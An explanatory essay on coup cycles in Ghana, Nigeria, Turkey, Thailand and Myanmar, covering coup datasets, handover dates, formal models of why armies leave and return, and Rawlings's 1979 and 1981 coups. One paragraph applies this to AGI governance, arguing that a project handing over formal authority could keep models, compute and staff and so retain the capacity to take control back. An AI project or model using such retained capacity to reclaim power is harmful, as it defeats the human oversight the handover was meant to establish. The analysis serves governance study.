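# Coup cycles: why armies that handed over power could take it back, and what this means for an AGI project that hands over control

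## What is a coup cycle, and which handovers were reversed?

A coup cycle is a recurring sequence in which soldiers overthrow a government, rule for a while, return office to elected civilians, and remove the civilians again some years later. Ghana, Nigeria, Turkey and Thailand all went through it in the second half of the twentieth century, most of them more than once, and Thailand went through it again in the twenty-first. *Government and Politics*, a chapter of a country study of Ghana, counts nine governments there before January 1993, six of them military. In all four countries, the officers who left office did not disband the army that had put them there. The main subject here is how much that explains the later coups.

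### Coups and how people count them

A coup is an illegal seizure of executive power by soldiers, or by others inside the state, using force or the threat of it. Powell and Thyne (2011), in *Global instances of coups from 1950 to 2010*, turned roughly this idea into rules for a widely used dataset. An attempt must be illegal, so a parliamentary vote that brings down a premier does not count. It must be overt, which excludes plots and rumours (governments sometimes invent these to justify repression). The people behind it must belong to the state, so Tanzania's removal of the Ugandan dictator Idi Amin in 1979 was an invasion, not a coup. The attempt succeeds if the plotters hold power for at least seven days, a threshold Powell and Thyne admit is somewhat arbitrary. By this rule, the Soviet officials who pushed Mikhail Gorbachev aside in 1991 failed, because they did so for only three days.

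These rules make a large difference to the count. Powell and Thyne merged 14 earlier lists, checked 1,259 alleged coups against news archives and other records, and rejected about 810. The rejected cases included 171 with no evidence that anything had happened, 167 in which nobody had openly tried to take power, and 153 that were rebel or insurgent fighting. Their final list had 457 attempts between 1950 and 2010, of which 227 succeeded.

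Thailand shows most clearly how the number of coups depends on the definition. New Mandala's *Counting Thailand's coups*, a blog post that invited readers to correct it, lists 11 successes and 9 failures up to 2006. Two of the failures date from 1912 and 1917, before the 1932 revolt that ended the absolute monarchy. Removing those two and adding the 2014 coup gives 12 successes in 19 attempts, the same total as in CMI's *Thailand*, a commentary that a Norwegian research institute published just after that coup. The counts now in circulation are higher. Political Prisoners in Thailand's *On military coups* (2026) repeats a count of 13 successes in 22 attempts, which its source credits to the Council on Foreign Relations, an American think tank. Winiecki's *Tajlandia* (2026) gives the same figures. Soonruth Bunyamanee, in the *Bangkok Post*, counted 25 coups and attempts.

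Some of the difference comes from years like 1971. That November, the sitting prime minister, Thanom Kittikachorn, suspended the constitution and dissolved parliament, according to the University of Central Arkansas' chronology *Thailand (1932-present)*. New Mandala lists this as a coup. Powell and Thyne's rules would leave it out, because they exclude cases where a leader already in office seizes extra power. The coups of 2006 and 2014, which matter most for the handovers below, are not in dispute.

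### Juntas, handovers and reversals

A junta is the group of officers that rules after a coup. Ghana's National Liberation Council was a junta of eight members led by General Joseph Ankrah. It took control the day after the army overthrew President Kwame Nkrumah in February 1966.

A handover is the transfer of governing office from a junta to civilians, usually after an election. An election alone is not enough, because the junta may win it. A political scientist writing in The Conversation after Niger's 2023 coup, reporting joint work with Justin Hoyle, distinguishes juntas that leave executive power and stay out of the next election from juntas that rig it for their own candidate. Juntas withdrew in half of the 32 post-coup cases they studied, and the article gives Thailand after the 2006 coup as an example. By contrast, according to Reuters' *A tumultuous two decades in Thailand's politics*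 (2026), the army chief Prayuth Chan-ocha, who seized power in 2014, was still prime minister after the 2019 election, leading a government formed by an army-backed party. This report does not count that election as a handover.

A handover does not guarantee democracy either. *Economic Interdependence and Post-Coup Democratization* (Chacha and Powell, 2016) reports that between 16% and 25% of post-coup regimes had become democratic by the fifth year, depending on the classification used.

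A reversal occurs when, after a handover, the military seizes power or forces out a government. The term is deliberately broader than "coup". In 1997 Turkey's generals forced out the Islamist prime minister Necmettin Erbakan through pressure behind the scenes, without sending troops against him. In an interview for Taylor's *Map* (2016), a *Washington Post* article, Powell said that he and Thyne leave this event out because they cannot show that the generals broke the law. It counts as a reversal here because the army forced out an elected government.

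Thailand's 2008 change of government is probably best not counted as a coup, because a court ended the government. Powell and Thyne describe how, during mass protests that year, the Thai general Anupong "bluntly" advised Prime Minister Somchai Wongsawat to step down. Somchai stayed until the Constitutional Court dissolved his party.

### Giving up office and keeping the troops

A junta can give up office while its members or their colleagues keep control of the troops. On the day of the legal handover, the new ministers gain the right to give orders, but the same colonels still command the same battalions near the capital, and they remember which fellow officers joined the last coup. Retained capacity here means everything the outgoing rulers can still use to take power back: troops, weapons, command posts, networks, and the belief that others will obey.

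Ghana's 1969 handover has at least three defensible dates. The Progress Party won the election of 29 August, and the University of Central Arkansas' *Ghana (1957-present)* has its leader, Kofi Busia, forming a civilian government on 3 September. Austin's *Introduction* has him taking office on 1 October, when the Second Republic was inaugurated. The Center for Systemic Peace's *Ghana*, a coded history of the country's regimes, puts the real change later still. It has the junta keeping executive authority, renamed the Presidential Commission, until the National Assembly voted to disband it on 30 July 1970. The commission consisted of two army officers and a police officer, and Country Studies lists the soldier Akwasi Afrifa, the junta's last chairman, as a member. All three dates mark changes in who held executive office, while the army remained under its own officers throughout.

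The same gap could open in the governance of artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI able to do nearly all the economically useful work that people do. Some proposals would let a single project build AGI and govern with it for a time, then transfer authority to some wider body. The project could hand over formal authority sincerely and on schedule, and still hold the trained models, the computers that run them and the staff who know how to use both. Its promise not to take the authority back would then resemble a general's. Coup cycles are one of the few cases in which something similar has happened several times, so they give at least some evidence about when such promises hold, though armies and AI projects differ in many ways.

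### Who comes back

Sometimes the same people return to power. In Ghana, Flight Lieutenant Jerry Rawlings handed over to an elected president, Hilla Limann, in September 1979 and overthrew him on 31 December 1981. The Center for Systemic Peace attributes the second coup to "a group of ex-soldiers" who restored Rawlings to power. If that is right, Rawlings was relying less on a formal command than on followers who had organised as the June 4 Movement (named after the date of his first successful coup) to monitor the civilian government.

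In other cases, different officers of the same army take power back. General Olusegun Obasanjo's junta handed Nigeria to the elected president Shehu Shagari in 1979, and Obasanjo kept his word. But the army removed Shagari in 1983, and Major-General Muhammadu Buhari took over. A ruler's sincerity is therefore not enough to prevent a reversal, because a retiring general has little control over the officers who stay behind.

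An army can also force out a government without having to run the country. In March 1971 Turkey's commanders sent a memorandum that threatened a takeover, and Prime Minister Süleyman Demirel resigned while parliament went on sitting. A quieter campaign forced out Erbakan in 1997. In both years the threat was believable partly because the army had carried out a coup in 1960. Lists of coups will tend to undercount such cases, because a government that gives way early enough may leave no visible event to record.

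Some cases fall between the categories. Sani Abacha was a member, but not the leader, of the Nigerian junta that left office in August 1993. He stayed on in charge of defence under the interim government and seized power that November.

### The handovers and their reversals

The table dates each handover from the day a civilian government took office, except for Turkey in 1973, where the election is the better marker. Intervals are rounded to the nearest month.

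| Handover | Date of handover | Date of reversal | Months between | Who returned |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ghana 1969 | 3 September 1969 | 13 January 1972 | 28 | Other officers, led by Colonel Ignatius Acheampong |
| Ghana 1979 | 24 September 1979 | 31 December 1981 | 27 | Rawlings himself |
| Nigeria 1979 | 1 October 1979 | 31 December 1983 | 51 | Other officers, with Buhari as head of state |
| Nigeria 1993 | 26 August 1993 | 17 November 1993 | 3 | Abacha, a member of the outgoing junta |
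| Turkey 1961 | 20 November 1961 | 12 March 1971 | 112 | The commanders, who forced a resignation and did not rule directly |
| Turkey 1973 | 14 October 1973 (election) | 12 September 1980 | 83 | Other officers, led by General Kenan Evren |
| Turkey 1983 | 13 December 1983 | 18 June 1997 | 162 | The generals, who forced a resignation and did not rule |
| Thailand 1992 | 23 September 1992 | 19 September 2006 | 168 | Other officers, led by General Sonthi Boonyaratglin |
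| Thailand 2007–08 | 29 January 2008 | 22 May 2014 | 76 | Other officers, led by General Prayuth |

The Ghanaian and Thai dates come from the University of Central Arkansas, except 22 May 2014, which comes from the forecasting blog Predictive Heuristics (2014). The exact days for Nigeria and Turkey are the ones commonly given, but they have weaker support. *Cases of Democratic Breakdown 1950 to 2008* (2021) confirms only the years, 1983 for Nigeria and 1980 for Turkey.

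Several rows depend on a judgement about when, or whether, a handover took place. Counting Ghana's first handover from the end of the Presidential Commission cuts the interval from 28 months to 17. Thailand's 1991 junta dissolved itself on 21 April 1992, but General Suchinda Kraprayoon, one of its leaders, was already prime minister. He resigned on 24 May, after clashes between troops and demonstrators killed more than 100 people, and an interim government ran the country until Chuan Leekpai took office in September. The next Thai handover has two dates because the election was on 23 December 2007 and the new cabinet followed five weeks later.

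Nigeria in 1993 and Turkey in 1973 are the weakest entries. Ernest Shonekan, who headed Nigeria's interim government, was unelected. The outgoing ruler, General Ibrahim Babangida, had appointed him after annulling an election. The list of democratic breakdowns has no Nigerian entry for 1993, presumably because no elected government fell. In Turkey, the commanders had worked through civilian cabinets after their memorandum, so the 1973 handover ended a period of military supervision rather than rule by a junta.

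Even with those caveats, the intervals vary widely, from under three months to almost exactly fourteen years, with a median of 76 months. The army kept its troops in every case, so this cannot by itself explain why one government lasted two years and another fourteen. East Asia Forum's *Reconsidering the role of the military in Thailand* (2012) attributes the long Thai gap to the bloodshed of May 1992, after which the military "studiously avoided" another coup, though it could presumably have staged one at any point in those years. On this reading, the armies' retained capacity made a reversal possible, and the officers' willingness to use it determined the timing.

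The table also includes only handovers that the military later reversed, so it cannot show that keeping the troops makes a reversal more likely. Nigeria's army kept its troops after the 1999 handover too, and it has not taken power since.

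## Why do armies give up power, and why can neither side promise that it will last?

An army that holds office and most of the guns can usually stay in power for a while. Political scientists have several explanations for why juntas leave anyway. Most identify motives for leaving that give officers little reason to stay out afterwards.

### What pushes soldiers out of office

The end of military rule is usually explained by a split among the officers. Geddes (1999), in *What Do We Know About Democratization After Twenty Years?*, reviewed the research and compiled data on 163 authoritarian regimes. She separated regimes in which a group of officers decides who rules from those run by one party or one person. In her account, the end of military rule usually begins with a quarrel among the officers, while factions in the other regimes have stronger reasons to stay united. Case studies of Latin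 America and Greece fit this account well, but Africa fits it less well. Geddes discusses a study of 42 African countries by Bratton and van de Walle, who found that rulers there mostly resisted change for as long as they could and gave way to pressure from below. She thinks regime type explains the difference, since juntas are more likely to split than one-party or personal regimes.

Officers may also give up power because ruling damages the army. Eric Nordlinger argued in a 1977 study of soldiers in politics that the great majority of coups are at least partly about the army's interests as an institution. The same motive could lead officers to leave once governing starts to divide the ranks or turn the public against them. The Thai army's long absence from power after the killings of May 1992 is some evidence for this. This explanation is hard to separate from the argument about splits,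 though, because a split is itself a kind of damage.

Economic failure is better established as a cause. Geddes reports that virtually all specialists think poor economic performance makes authoritarian regimes more likely to break down, and that most statistical studies support this. But it also makes democracies more likely to break down, so after a slump pushes out one junta, a later slump can help another take power.

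Foreign governments can make staying in power less attractive to an army. *A Theory of Elite-Initiated Democratization, Illustrated With the Case of Myanmar* (Fearon and Francois, 2026) describes generals who wanted an end to sanctions, more investment and less dependence on China, and who knew that Western money would arrive only if the opposition took part in elections. In the paper's model, this incentive works only if the army can keep some of the money.

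The leaders must also consider their own safety. Geddes, Wright and Frantz catalogued 280 autocratic regimes in *Autocratic Breakdown and Regime Transitions* and found that about half of all regime changes lead to another autocracy. A dictator who loses office therefore has a good chance of facing another dictator. Debs (2010) modelled this situation as a game between a leader and several factions. The leader decides whether to democratise, the players decide whether he leaves office and, if so, whether to kill him, and the survivors divide the spoils. In the model, a leader who is more capable of violence is more likely to be killed, because he cannot credibly promise not to use that capacity later. *Living by the Sword and Dying by the Sword?* (Debs, 2016) argues that democracy reduces this problem. Elections reward other skills, so an elected successor has less to fear from a retired general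 and less reason to get rid of him.

Chicago Policy Review's *What Makes Military Dictators Transition Out of Dictatorships?* gives that article's figures for 1946 to 2004. Autocratic successors killed 28 of the 203 military dictators they replaced (14%) and 21 of 275 other dictators (8%). Democratic successors killed none of the 51 military dictators or 45 other dictators they replaced. If the risk for military dictators had still been 14%, the probability that all 51 would survive would be about 1 in 2,000, so chance is unlikely to explain the gap. Selection might explain part of it, because dictators who expected to be spared would have been more willing to hold an election.

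Tanaka, in *Retirement Planning for Dictators*, also argues that autocrats who hold competitive elections tend to fare better after leaving office. Albertus and Menaldo (2014), in *Dealing with Dictators*, found that democracies differ a good deal in how they treat former dictators, and that those that inherit the old regime's constitution punish them less. But the protection lasts only as long as the democracy does, because a retired general whose civilian successors fall to another coup then has to deal with a new dictator.

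### The commitment problem

A departing general wants something in return for leaving, such as immunity from trial, a decent budget or a say over promotions. The civilians want him to stay out of politics. Both sides could gain from this bargain, and both may intend to keep it when they make it.

A commitment problem arises when a deal fails because one side will later gain by breaking its promise and nothing can stop it. Handovers of power have this problem on both sides. Neither soldiers nor civilians can bind themselves or their successors, such as future colonels or the parties that win later elections, to leave the other side alone. Albertus and Menaldo stress that these later parties have even less reason to respect the original pact because they took no part in it.

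Geddes thought exit deals were usually unenforceable for this reason. She wrote of the outgoing rulers: "Much of their bargaining power disappears the minute they leave office." A strong regime can negotiate better terms than a weak one, but she thought those terms might matter only briefly.

This does not fit well with the record of coups, since the armies of Ghana and Thailand clearly kept some bargaining power after they handed over government. An army loses the powers of office faster than its ability to stage a coup, which it may not lose at all. Two formal models cover cases where the army keeps some of its power.

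### Why a new democracy cannot buy off its army

Acemoglu, Ticchi and Vindigni (2010), in *A Theory of Military Dictatorships*, ask what a new democracy can offer an army that it does not want. Their story begins with a rich elite, which builds a strong army to hold down the citizens. When repression fails, the citizens take over the government and inherit the army, which they cannot disband for one period. The game then runs as follows:

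1. The government announces taxes and the soldiers' pay for this period.
2. The army decides whether to attempt a coup. If it does, the soldiers lose this period's pay.
3. If the army stays in barracks, the government disbands it in the next period, and the soldiers become ordinary workers for good.
4. If a coup succeeds, the soldiers rule for good and pay themselves everything the state can raise. If it fails, the government disbands the army.

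The result follows from step 3. In the basic model the army's only job is repression, so a democracy has no use for it and will always disband it at the first chance. The soldiers know this, and so they put no value on a promise of future pay. The government has to pay the whole price of their loyalty now. To prevent a coup, this period's pay $w$ must satisfy

$$w \;\geq\; \frac{\beta}{1-\beta}\,\gamma\,(w^M - a^L)$$

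Here $\beta$ is the discount factor (what a payment next period is worth compared with the same payment now) and $\gamma$ is the chance that a coup succeeds. A soldier gets $w^M$ each period under military rule and $a^L$ as an ordinary worker in a democracy. The right-hand side is his total gain from ruling instead of working, over all future periods, multiplied by the chance that the coup succeeds.

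A civilian government cannot raise more money than a junta could, so it can pay each soldier at most $w^M$. When a coup is likely enough to succeed, even $w^M$ is too little to prevent one, and the army attempts a coup. Below that level, the government always prefers to pay enough to prevent one. Inequality makes coups more likely because ex-soldiers earn less in an unequal society and a junta can take more.

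The coup is wasteful because it disrupts the economy, and both sides would do better if the government could credibly promise the army good pay in later years. Acemoglu and colleagues also prove that the outcome is the same even when every player can react to everything the others have done before, so informal understandings do not solve the problem.

### A worked example

This example uses invented numbers and a simpler set-up than the paper's, but the logic is the same. Suppose ruling is worth 10 a year to the army, and the army values next year's income at 0.9 of this year's. Ruling for ever is then worth 10 / (1 − 0.9) = 100. A coup succeeds with probability 0.6, and a failed one leaves the army 20 worse off through purges and prison sentences. So a coup is worth 0.6 × 100 − 0.4 × 20 = 52.

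Now let the civilians pay the army 6 a year. If the soldiers could count on this for ever, it would be worth 60, and they would stay in barracks. But suppose that each year brings a 20% chance that a reform cuts their pay to 2 for good, which would be worth 20. The value of staying out, $V$, is then this year's pay plus the discounted value of next year's prospects:

$$V = 6 + 0.9\,(0.8V + 0.2 \times 20)$$

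This gives about 34, so the soldiers stage a coup. Taking this year's pay and staging a coup next year, if reform has not come by then, would be worth about 47, still less than the 52 from a coup now. They therefore act before the reform, while the civilians are still paying them in full.

| What the army expects | Staying out is worth | A coup is worth | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pay of 6 a year for ever | 60 | 52 | No coup |
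| Pay of 6, with a 20% yearly chance of a permanent cut to 2 | 34 | 52 | Coup |
| The same pay and risk, but a coup succeeds only 40% of the time | 34 | 28 | No coup |
| Pay of 6, with a 2% yearly chance of the cut | 54 | 52 | No coup |

Under the 20% risk, the civilians would have to pay about 11 a year to keep the soldiers out of power, which is more than ruling brings in. They have two better options. They can lower a coup's chance of success below about 45%, which makes staying out the soldiers' better choice again. Or they can make their promise more believable, but at a pay of 6 the yearly chance of the cut would have to fall below about 3%. Even a small risk of a cut matters a lot because the soldiers face it every year.

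### Oil, foreign enemies and Costa Rica

Acemoglu and colleagues extend the model in two ways that matter for the cases here, the first of which is to add natural resources. Soldiers who seize power can split the oil money among themselves, whereas a democracy spends it on public services. Oil also gives the civilian government more money to pay the army, but not enough to offset the larger gain from a coup. In the worked example, if oil raised the value of ruling from 10 to 15 a year, a coup would be worth 82, and even guaranteed pay of 6 would no longer prevent it. They name Nigeria as one of the countries where oil made power more valuable.

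Foreign threats have the opposite effect. A government that needs its army for defence will not disband it until the danger has passed, so soldiers have more reason to believe that their pay will continue. In the extended model, the longer a foreign threat is likely to last, the more likely the new democracy is to survive. So a stronger army is not always worse for a new democracy, contrary to what some earlier scholars supposed. Turkey fits this result poorly, since its army took power in 1960 and 1980 even though the country bordered the Soviet Union throughout the Cold War. One country cannot refute a claim about likelihoods, but the Turkish coups suggest that officers there cared about more than the size of their budget.

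Costa Rica is the paper's main example of a country that abolished its army. It disbanded its forces in 1949 and became, in the paper's description, the most stable democracy in Latin America, while the armies of Guatemala and El Salvador set up dictatorships. The contrast fits the model, but Costa Rica also had more equal landholding than its neighbours, which should have helped its democracy anyway. And a short civil war had already decimated the army, so the politicians did not have to confront a strong one.

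The model also cannot explain why officers who already rule would allow a civilian government, though it can explain why an army attacks a new one. Military rule in the model is permanent, so no junta ever hands over power, and democracy arrives only when an elite loses control of the citizens or gives it up.

### Why a veto on paper is not enough

In Fearon and Francois's model, an army in office keeps all of the state's income, but each year there is a small chance that a revolution will overthrow it and wreck part of the economy. Handing over power removes that risk, so in principle there is more to share.

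In the first version of the model, the army can hand over power completely. The civilians then control all the money and decide each year how much to give the soldiers, who can accept or attempt a coup. The army never agrees to leave, because the civilians would pay it just enough to prevent a coup, and a coup launched from outside the government is worth less than already being in it. Officers find it harder to organise once they are out of office, and the new government has time to prepare resistance. In the worked example, the junta would give up something worth nearly 100 for an income that the civilians would soon cut to 52. The army refuses to leave however small its loss of strength would be.

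Many outgoing regimes try to protect themselves with an exit constitution, which is written under the old regime and governs politics after the handover. Albertus and Menaldo count 80 democratic transitions since 1945, of which 39 took place under such a constitution, including Turkey's in 1983. Fearon and Francois doubt that the text by itself gives the old regime much protection. An elected government can call it illegitimate or get around it one clause at a time, and each step can be too small to be worth a coup.

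Albertus and Menaldo are more optimistic about paper. They argue that an exit constitution can enforce itself for several reasons:

- Its opponents may find it too hard to assemble a coalition large enough to change it.
- The old elite can use any breach as a signal to act together.
- A government that ignores the clauses it dislikes weakens its authority over the rest of the law.
- The old elite can use its early advantages to entrench itself, for example by redrawing electoral districts.

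Albertus and Menaldo found that dictators who left such constitutions behind between 1875 and 2004 were less likely to suffer severe punishment. But a regime strong enough to impose a constitution is probably strong enough to keep other advantages, and Albertus and Menaldo list continuing military influence among the ways these constitutions protect former dictators. The finding is therefore compatible with both views.

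Fearon and Francois's solution is for the army to keep direct control of part of the state's income. Parliament can pass a law about a mine, but if soldiers guard the mine and their relatives sell what it produces, the law has no effect until someone takes the mine by force. The civilians would have to start that fight, and in most years they will prefer to accept the arrangement. The army can then expect more than a coup would be worth to it, so leaving becomes worthwhile. Foreign aid affects the army's incentive to leave only in this version of the model, because after a complete handover the civilians would capture all the aid.

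The arrangement can end in a coup or in the consolidation of democracy, which in the model means that the army can no longer threaten a coup. Civilians then give the soldiers nothing. Both sides know from the start that this may happen, and a junta may accept the risk if the date is uncertain and probably distant. But sometimes an election result or turmoil inside the army warns the soldiers that consolidation is near. The army then always stages a coup, because this is its last chance and it will get nothing after consolidation. Fearon and Francois add that civilians could sometimes buy the army out with a large one-off payment, if they were able to offer it in time.

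### Myanmar, 2008–2021

Fearon and Francois built their model with Myanmar in mind, so the case illustrates their argument but doesn't test it. The junta wrote a constitution and put it to a stage-managed referendum in 2008. The constitution reserved a quarter of the seats in parliament for officers, enough to block any amendment, and kept three ministries under military control. It also barred Aung San Suu Kyi, the leader of the opposition National League for Democracy (NLD), from the presidency because she had close relatives with foreign citizenship. The NLD boycotted the 2010 election but entered by-elections in 2012 and won 43 of the 45 contested seats. Western governments began to ease sanctions, and aid and investment increased sharply. In 2015 the NLD won three-quarters of the elected seats.

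The protections on paper began to weaken at once. Ko Ni, a constitutional lawyer who advised Aung San Suu Kyi, proposed a new post of State Counsellor "above" the president, which the constitution did not expressly forbid. In January 2016 the army signaled that a coup was possible, but it then acquiesced, and she became the country's leader in all but title. The civilians had changed the terms, but not quite enough to provoke a coup. Ko Ni went on to talk about a referendum on a new constitution. In January 2017 a gunman shot him dead at Yangon airport. The alleged mastermind was a former lieutenant colonel, and many people took the killing as a warning to the NLD.

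What the army held directly was harder to take. Fearon and Francois name three sources of income and influence:

- The Home Ministry's General Administration Department ran the country from day to day, so officers could obstruct any policy they disliked.
- Military-connected firms controlled the jade trade in the north. The campaign group Global Witness valued jade production at $31 billion for 2014, about half of official GDP, though the true figure may be lower.
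- Generals' families controlled two conglomerates through which much foreign investment had to pass.

The NLD made small attempts to reduce the army's powers but never tried to seize them. The army's constitutional veto also had some effect, at least while the army stood behind it. In January 2020 the NLD proposed 114 constitutional amendments to reduce the army's role, and the officers in parliament defeated every one.

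In November 2020 the NLD won a larger share of the vote than in 2015, although its record in government had disappointed many people. It won even in places such as Kengtung, where many voters were serving soldiers. Desertions from the army had also risen. The NLD's economic advisers planned second-term reforms that would have cut into the army's businesses. On 1 February 2021, the day the new parliament was due to meet, the army arrested Aung San Suu Kyi and took over. It alleged electoral fraud but never produced evidence.

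Fearon and Francois read the election as the warning in their model. In their account, the generals saw that they could not win elections, were losing support in their own ranks, and would be weaker after another five years of NLD government. Last-minute talks failed, either because Aung San Suu Kyi offered too little or because the generals did not believe her. This is plausible, but the army is secretive and nobody outside it knows how the decision was made. Morten Pedersen, a Myanmar specialist whom they cite, also mentions the personal ambition of the commander, Min Aung Hlaing, who wanted to be head of state and could not become one through an election. If the generals weighed the value of a coup, they probably overrated it. The resistance grew into a civil war that was still going on in January 2026, with the regime holding less than half the country.

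### Why the same force lets an army leave and lets it return

In Acemoglu and colleagues' model, a new democracy is safe when a coup would probably fail. But in Fearon and Francois's model, the army agrees to leave only if a coup would probably succeed, because its strength stops the civilians from taking what it has kept.

Putting illustrative numbers into Fearon and Francois's formulas suggests how strong an army might need to be before it hands over power. With a discount factor of 0.9, a 5% yearly risk of revolution, and a revolution that would permanently destroy half the state's income, the army hands over only if a later coup would succeed at least 78% of the time and the yearly chance of consolidation is below about 6%. If foreign aid raises total income by a quarter for as long as the elected government lasts, these thresholds become 62% and 10%, so the army can accept a weaker position,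 though still a strong one. Different assumptions would change these figures a good deal, but throughout the model a junta that expects to lose its strength quickly will not leave voluntarily.

Juntas that would lose the means to return are the least likely to hand over power voluntarily, so the voluntary handovers in the historical record will tend to be reversible, whatever the officers intended. The armies that did give up the means to return mostly had little choice. Geddes, summarising earlier work, notes that the Argentine and Greek militaries left in disgrace and had little leverage over what came next. None of the armies in Ghana, Nigeria, Turkey or Thailand left office after losing a war, and each could still bargain from strength.

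## Why did Rawlings hand over power in 1979 and take it back in 1981?

Ghana in 1979 fits the previous section's models badly, because they treat an army as a single player that leaves office while it is still strong. The people who left office in Ghana were junior officers and enlisted men who had spent 112 days shooting, jailing and humiliating their commanders. Their chairman, Flight Lieutenant Jerry Rawlings, soon lost his place in the air force as well, but he was back in power 27 months after the handover.

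### The mutiny that failed and the one that succeeded

Ghana's senior officers were already preparing to hand over power when Rawlings first acted against them. Ignatius Acheampong, who took power in 1972, had proposed elections without political parties, which many Ghanaians saw as a trick to keep soldiers in charge. His colleagues removed him in July 1978. His successor, General Fred Akuffo, allowed parties to form and let an assembly write a constitution. He set elections for June 1979 and the start of civilian rule for 1 July.

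Akuffo had also promised to hold corrupt officers to account. According to Africa Confidential's *What will Rawlings do?* (1979), a newsletter report from the month of the uprising, he set up commissions of inquiry, but none of the suspects appeared in court. Acheampong lost his rank and had to stay in his home village, but he reputedly had a fortune hidden away.

On 15 May 1979 Rawlings tried to seize power and failed. EAUMF's *May 15, 1979* reprints an account that his friend Boakye-Djan, a company commander in the 5th Battalion, gave years later. Rawlings took a small armoured car at gunpoint and drove to the battalion's barracks in Accra to force Boakye-Djan to join him. Boakye-Djan was out, and the driver ran the car into a ditch. Rawlings withdrew to the air force station, where men from the 5th Battalion and the Reconnaissance Regiment arrested him.

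The court martial helped Rawlings far more than the mutiny had. According to *Managing election-related violence for democratic stability in Ghana*, he took all the blame and asked the court to free his men, and the courtroom cheered. Then the prosecutor praised the accused. In *Review of Petitions*, Ghana's National Reconciliation Commission, which a later government set up to examine past abuses, concluded that the prosecutor was angry with Akuffo's council, whose members he accused of taking a $2 million bribe to stop another case.

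Soldiers freed Rawlings on 4 June, before the trial could finish. Accounts differ on who led them. Graphic Online's *Lessons in Ghana's history* names Lance Corporal Tasiri of the 5th Battalion, while Africa Confidential heard that it was an air force corporal. In a statement published by MyJoyOnline (2020), Daniel Akata-Pore credits a Corporal Sarkodie, also of the 5th Battalion. Akata-Pore was a sergeant who later joined Rawlings's second plot and then turned against him. If Tasiri or Sarkodie was involved, part of the unit that arrested Rawlings in May released him less than three weeks later.

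Rawlings went on the radio and called on the junior ranks to mutiny. The head of the army, General Neville Odartey-Wellington, shot his way into the broadcasting station with an armoured car and announced that the coup had failed, then softened this to an appeal for talks. The mutineers killed him later that day as they stormed a police station. Other soldiers went to the home of Colonel Joseph Enninful, who had presided over the court martial, and shot him and his wife. Only part of the army joined the mutiny. Africa Confidential described a mutiny by a few junior air force officers and some junior members of the 5th Battalion, and reported that the elite 1st Battalion at Tema at first stayed loyal to its officers.

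### The purge and the election

The mutineers formed the Armed Forces Revolutionary Council (AFRC), with Rawlings as chairman. Fewer than half its members were officers. Early on 16 June soldiers shot Acheampong and another general without even a sham trial. Voting in the general election began two days later. On 26 June a firing squad shot six more senior officers, including Akuffo, in front of a large crowd.

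The Reconciliation Commission reproduces a published account by Joss Aryee, a reporter who watched the second execution. A member of the council told him that morning that nobody wanted to sign the death warrant, "least of all the Chairman", and that the delay had set off a bitter quarrel. If so, Rawlings was partly following his own men.

One of the six was Akwasi Afrifa, the last chairman of the junta that had handed over power in 1969. In a letter to Acheampong about a year before Acheampong's fall, Afrifa wondered what would happen if somebody lined up all the former coup-makers and shot them to discourage others. He also wrote that he would be stupid to wait on his farm for vengeance. The elected government he had handed power to no longer existed, and the soldiers of 1979 had no reason to honour any understanding he had with it.

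The purge reached well below the top leaders. Soldiers forcibly shaved the heads of senior officers. More than seventy officers, police and civilians went before an interrogation panel or a special court, and the panel had prisoners beaten before their trials. The judges sat behind a screen, and trials typically took a few minutes. One lieutenant colonel received a sentence of 105 years.

The election still went ahead. According to Country Studies, the People's National Party won 71 of the 140 seats on a turnout of 40%. Its leader, Hilla Limann, was a former diplomat with no personal following, and his party's factions often disagreed.

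### Why the council left

Rawlings met the presidential candidates soon after the coup and promised that the vote would take place on schedule. He kept that promise but put off the transfer of power to 1 October, though Limann took office on 24 September. The CIA's *Ghana: Rawlings Takes Charge Again* (1982), a declassified report, says he honoured a date that an earlier regime had set. This seems to be wrong, because the earlier date was 1 July. Boakye-Djan told the Reconciliation Commission that the rising had restored constitutional government, but the commission found that the rising had hindered its return.

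Several things made it difficult for the council to stay in power. The parties had already organised and Ghanaians had just voted, so the council would have had to overturn an election as well as a junta. It had also described its job as limited, with one decree calling it "house-cleaning" within the armed forces. The executions angered foreign governments, and Nigeria cut off Ghana's oil. According to the CIA, Rawlings's popularity was falling, and tribal infighting was slowing the government, which barely held together until the handover. Akata-Pore adds that the council put him on trial in August for plotting against it.

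The AFRC probably left because it was too weak to govern for long, although it could still kill almost anyone it chose. Unlike the army in Fearon and Francois's model, it had arranged to keep little except legal protection.

Rawlings also attached a condition to the handover. *People power — Mark II — for Ghana*, a January 1982 dispatch by the journalists Meredith and Duodu, quotes him warning that the new government would be overthrown if it became "corrupt or complacent", but he did not say who would decide when that had happened.

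### What the 1979 constitution protected

The AFRC wrote itself two indemnity clauses, legal provisions that protect outgoing rulers from prosecution. The first was an ordinary decree, the *Armed Forces Revolutionary Council (Indemnity) Act, 1979*, which appeared in the official gazette ten days before the handover and took effect retrospectively from 4 June. It barred the courts from hearing cases against the council or those who had acted under its authority.

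A later parliament could have repealed an ordinary decree, so the council also put protection in the constitution. The Constituent Assembly had finished its draft before the rising, and the AFRC enacted it with whatever changes it thought necessary. The transitional provisions in the *Constitution of the Third Republic of Ghana (Promulgation) Decree, 1979* include these rules:

- No court could hear a case about the coups of 1966, 1972 and 1979, or question anything the AFRC had done, even if the council had ignored the legal procedure.
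- No authority could reverse the confiscations and other penalties that the AFRC had imposed in its purge.
- A Special Tribunal would finish the special courts' pending cases and would alone try crimes uncovered by the council's committees of inquiry.
- Parliament could not amend any of these sections.

This exit constitution was unusual because it made the civilians continue the soldiers' purge as well as forgive it. The tribunal convicted at least one retired officer under Limann. But the constitution did not fully shield the soldiers' sentences from the courts. In August 1980 a High Court judge set aside the ten-year sentence that a "People's Court" in an army camp had given a sales manager.

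The protection covered only past acts. One section kept existing office-holders in their posts but expressly let the government retire them, and nothing guaranteed Rawlings a career in the air force. Fear of trial for what he did in 1979 probably played little part in the second coup, since neither the CIA nor Akata-Pore, who is no friend of his, mentions it as a motive. The constitution also gave every citizen the right to resist anyone trying to abolish it, but few people did so in December 1981.

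### What Rawlings lost and kept

| What he had in September 1979 | After the handover | Its part in the second coup |
|---|---|---|
| The chairmanship of the AFRC | Lost on 24 September | None |
| His air force commission | Lost within about two months | He could give no lawful orders |
| Fellow members of the AFRC | Some accepted study abroad, and he fell out with them | He had to find new partners |
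| Popularity with the enlisted men | Kept, though weaker by 1981 | His name helped to bring over the main camp in Accra |
| Contacts outside the chain of command | Kept, and extended | They recruited soldiers for him |
| A weakened officer corps | Limann did not repair it | Few units moved against the plotters |

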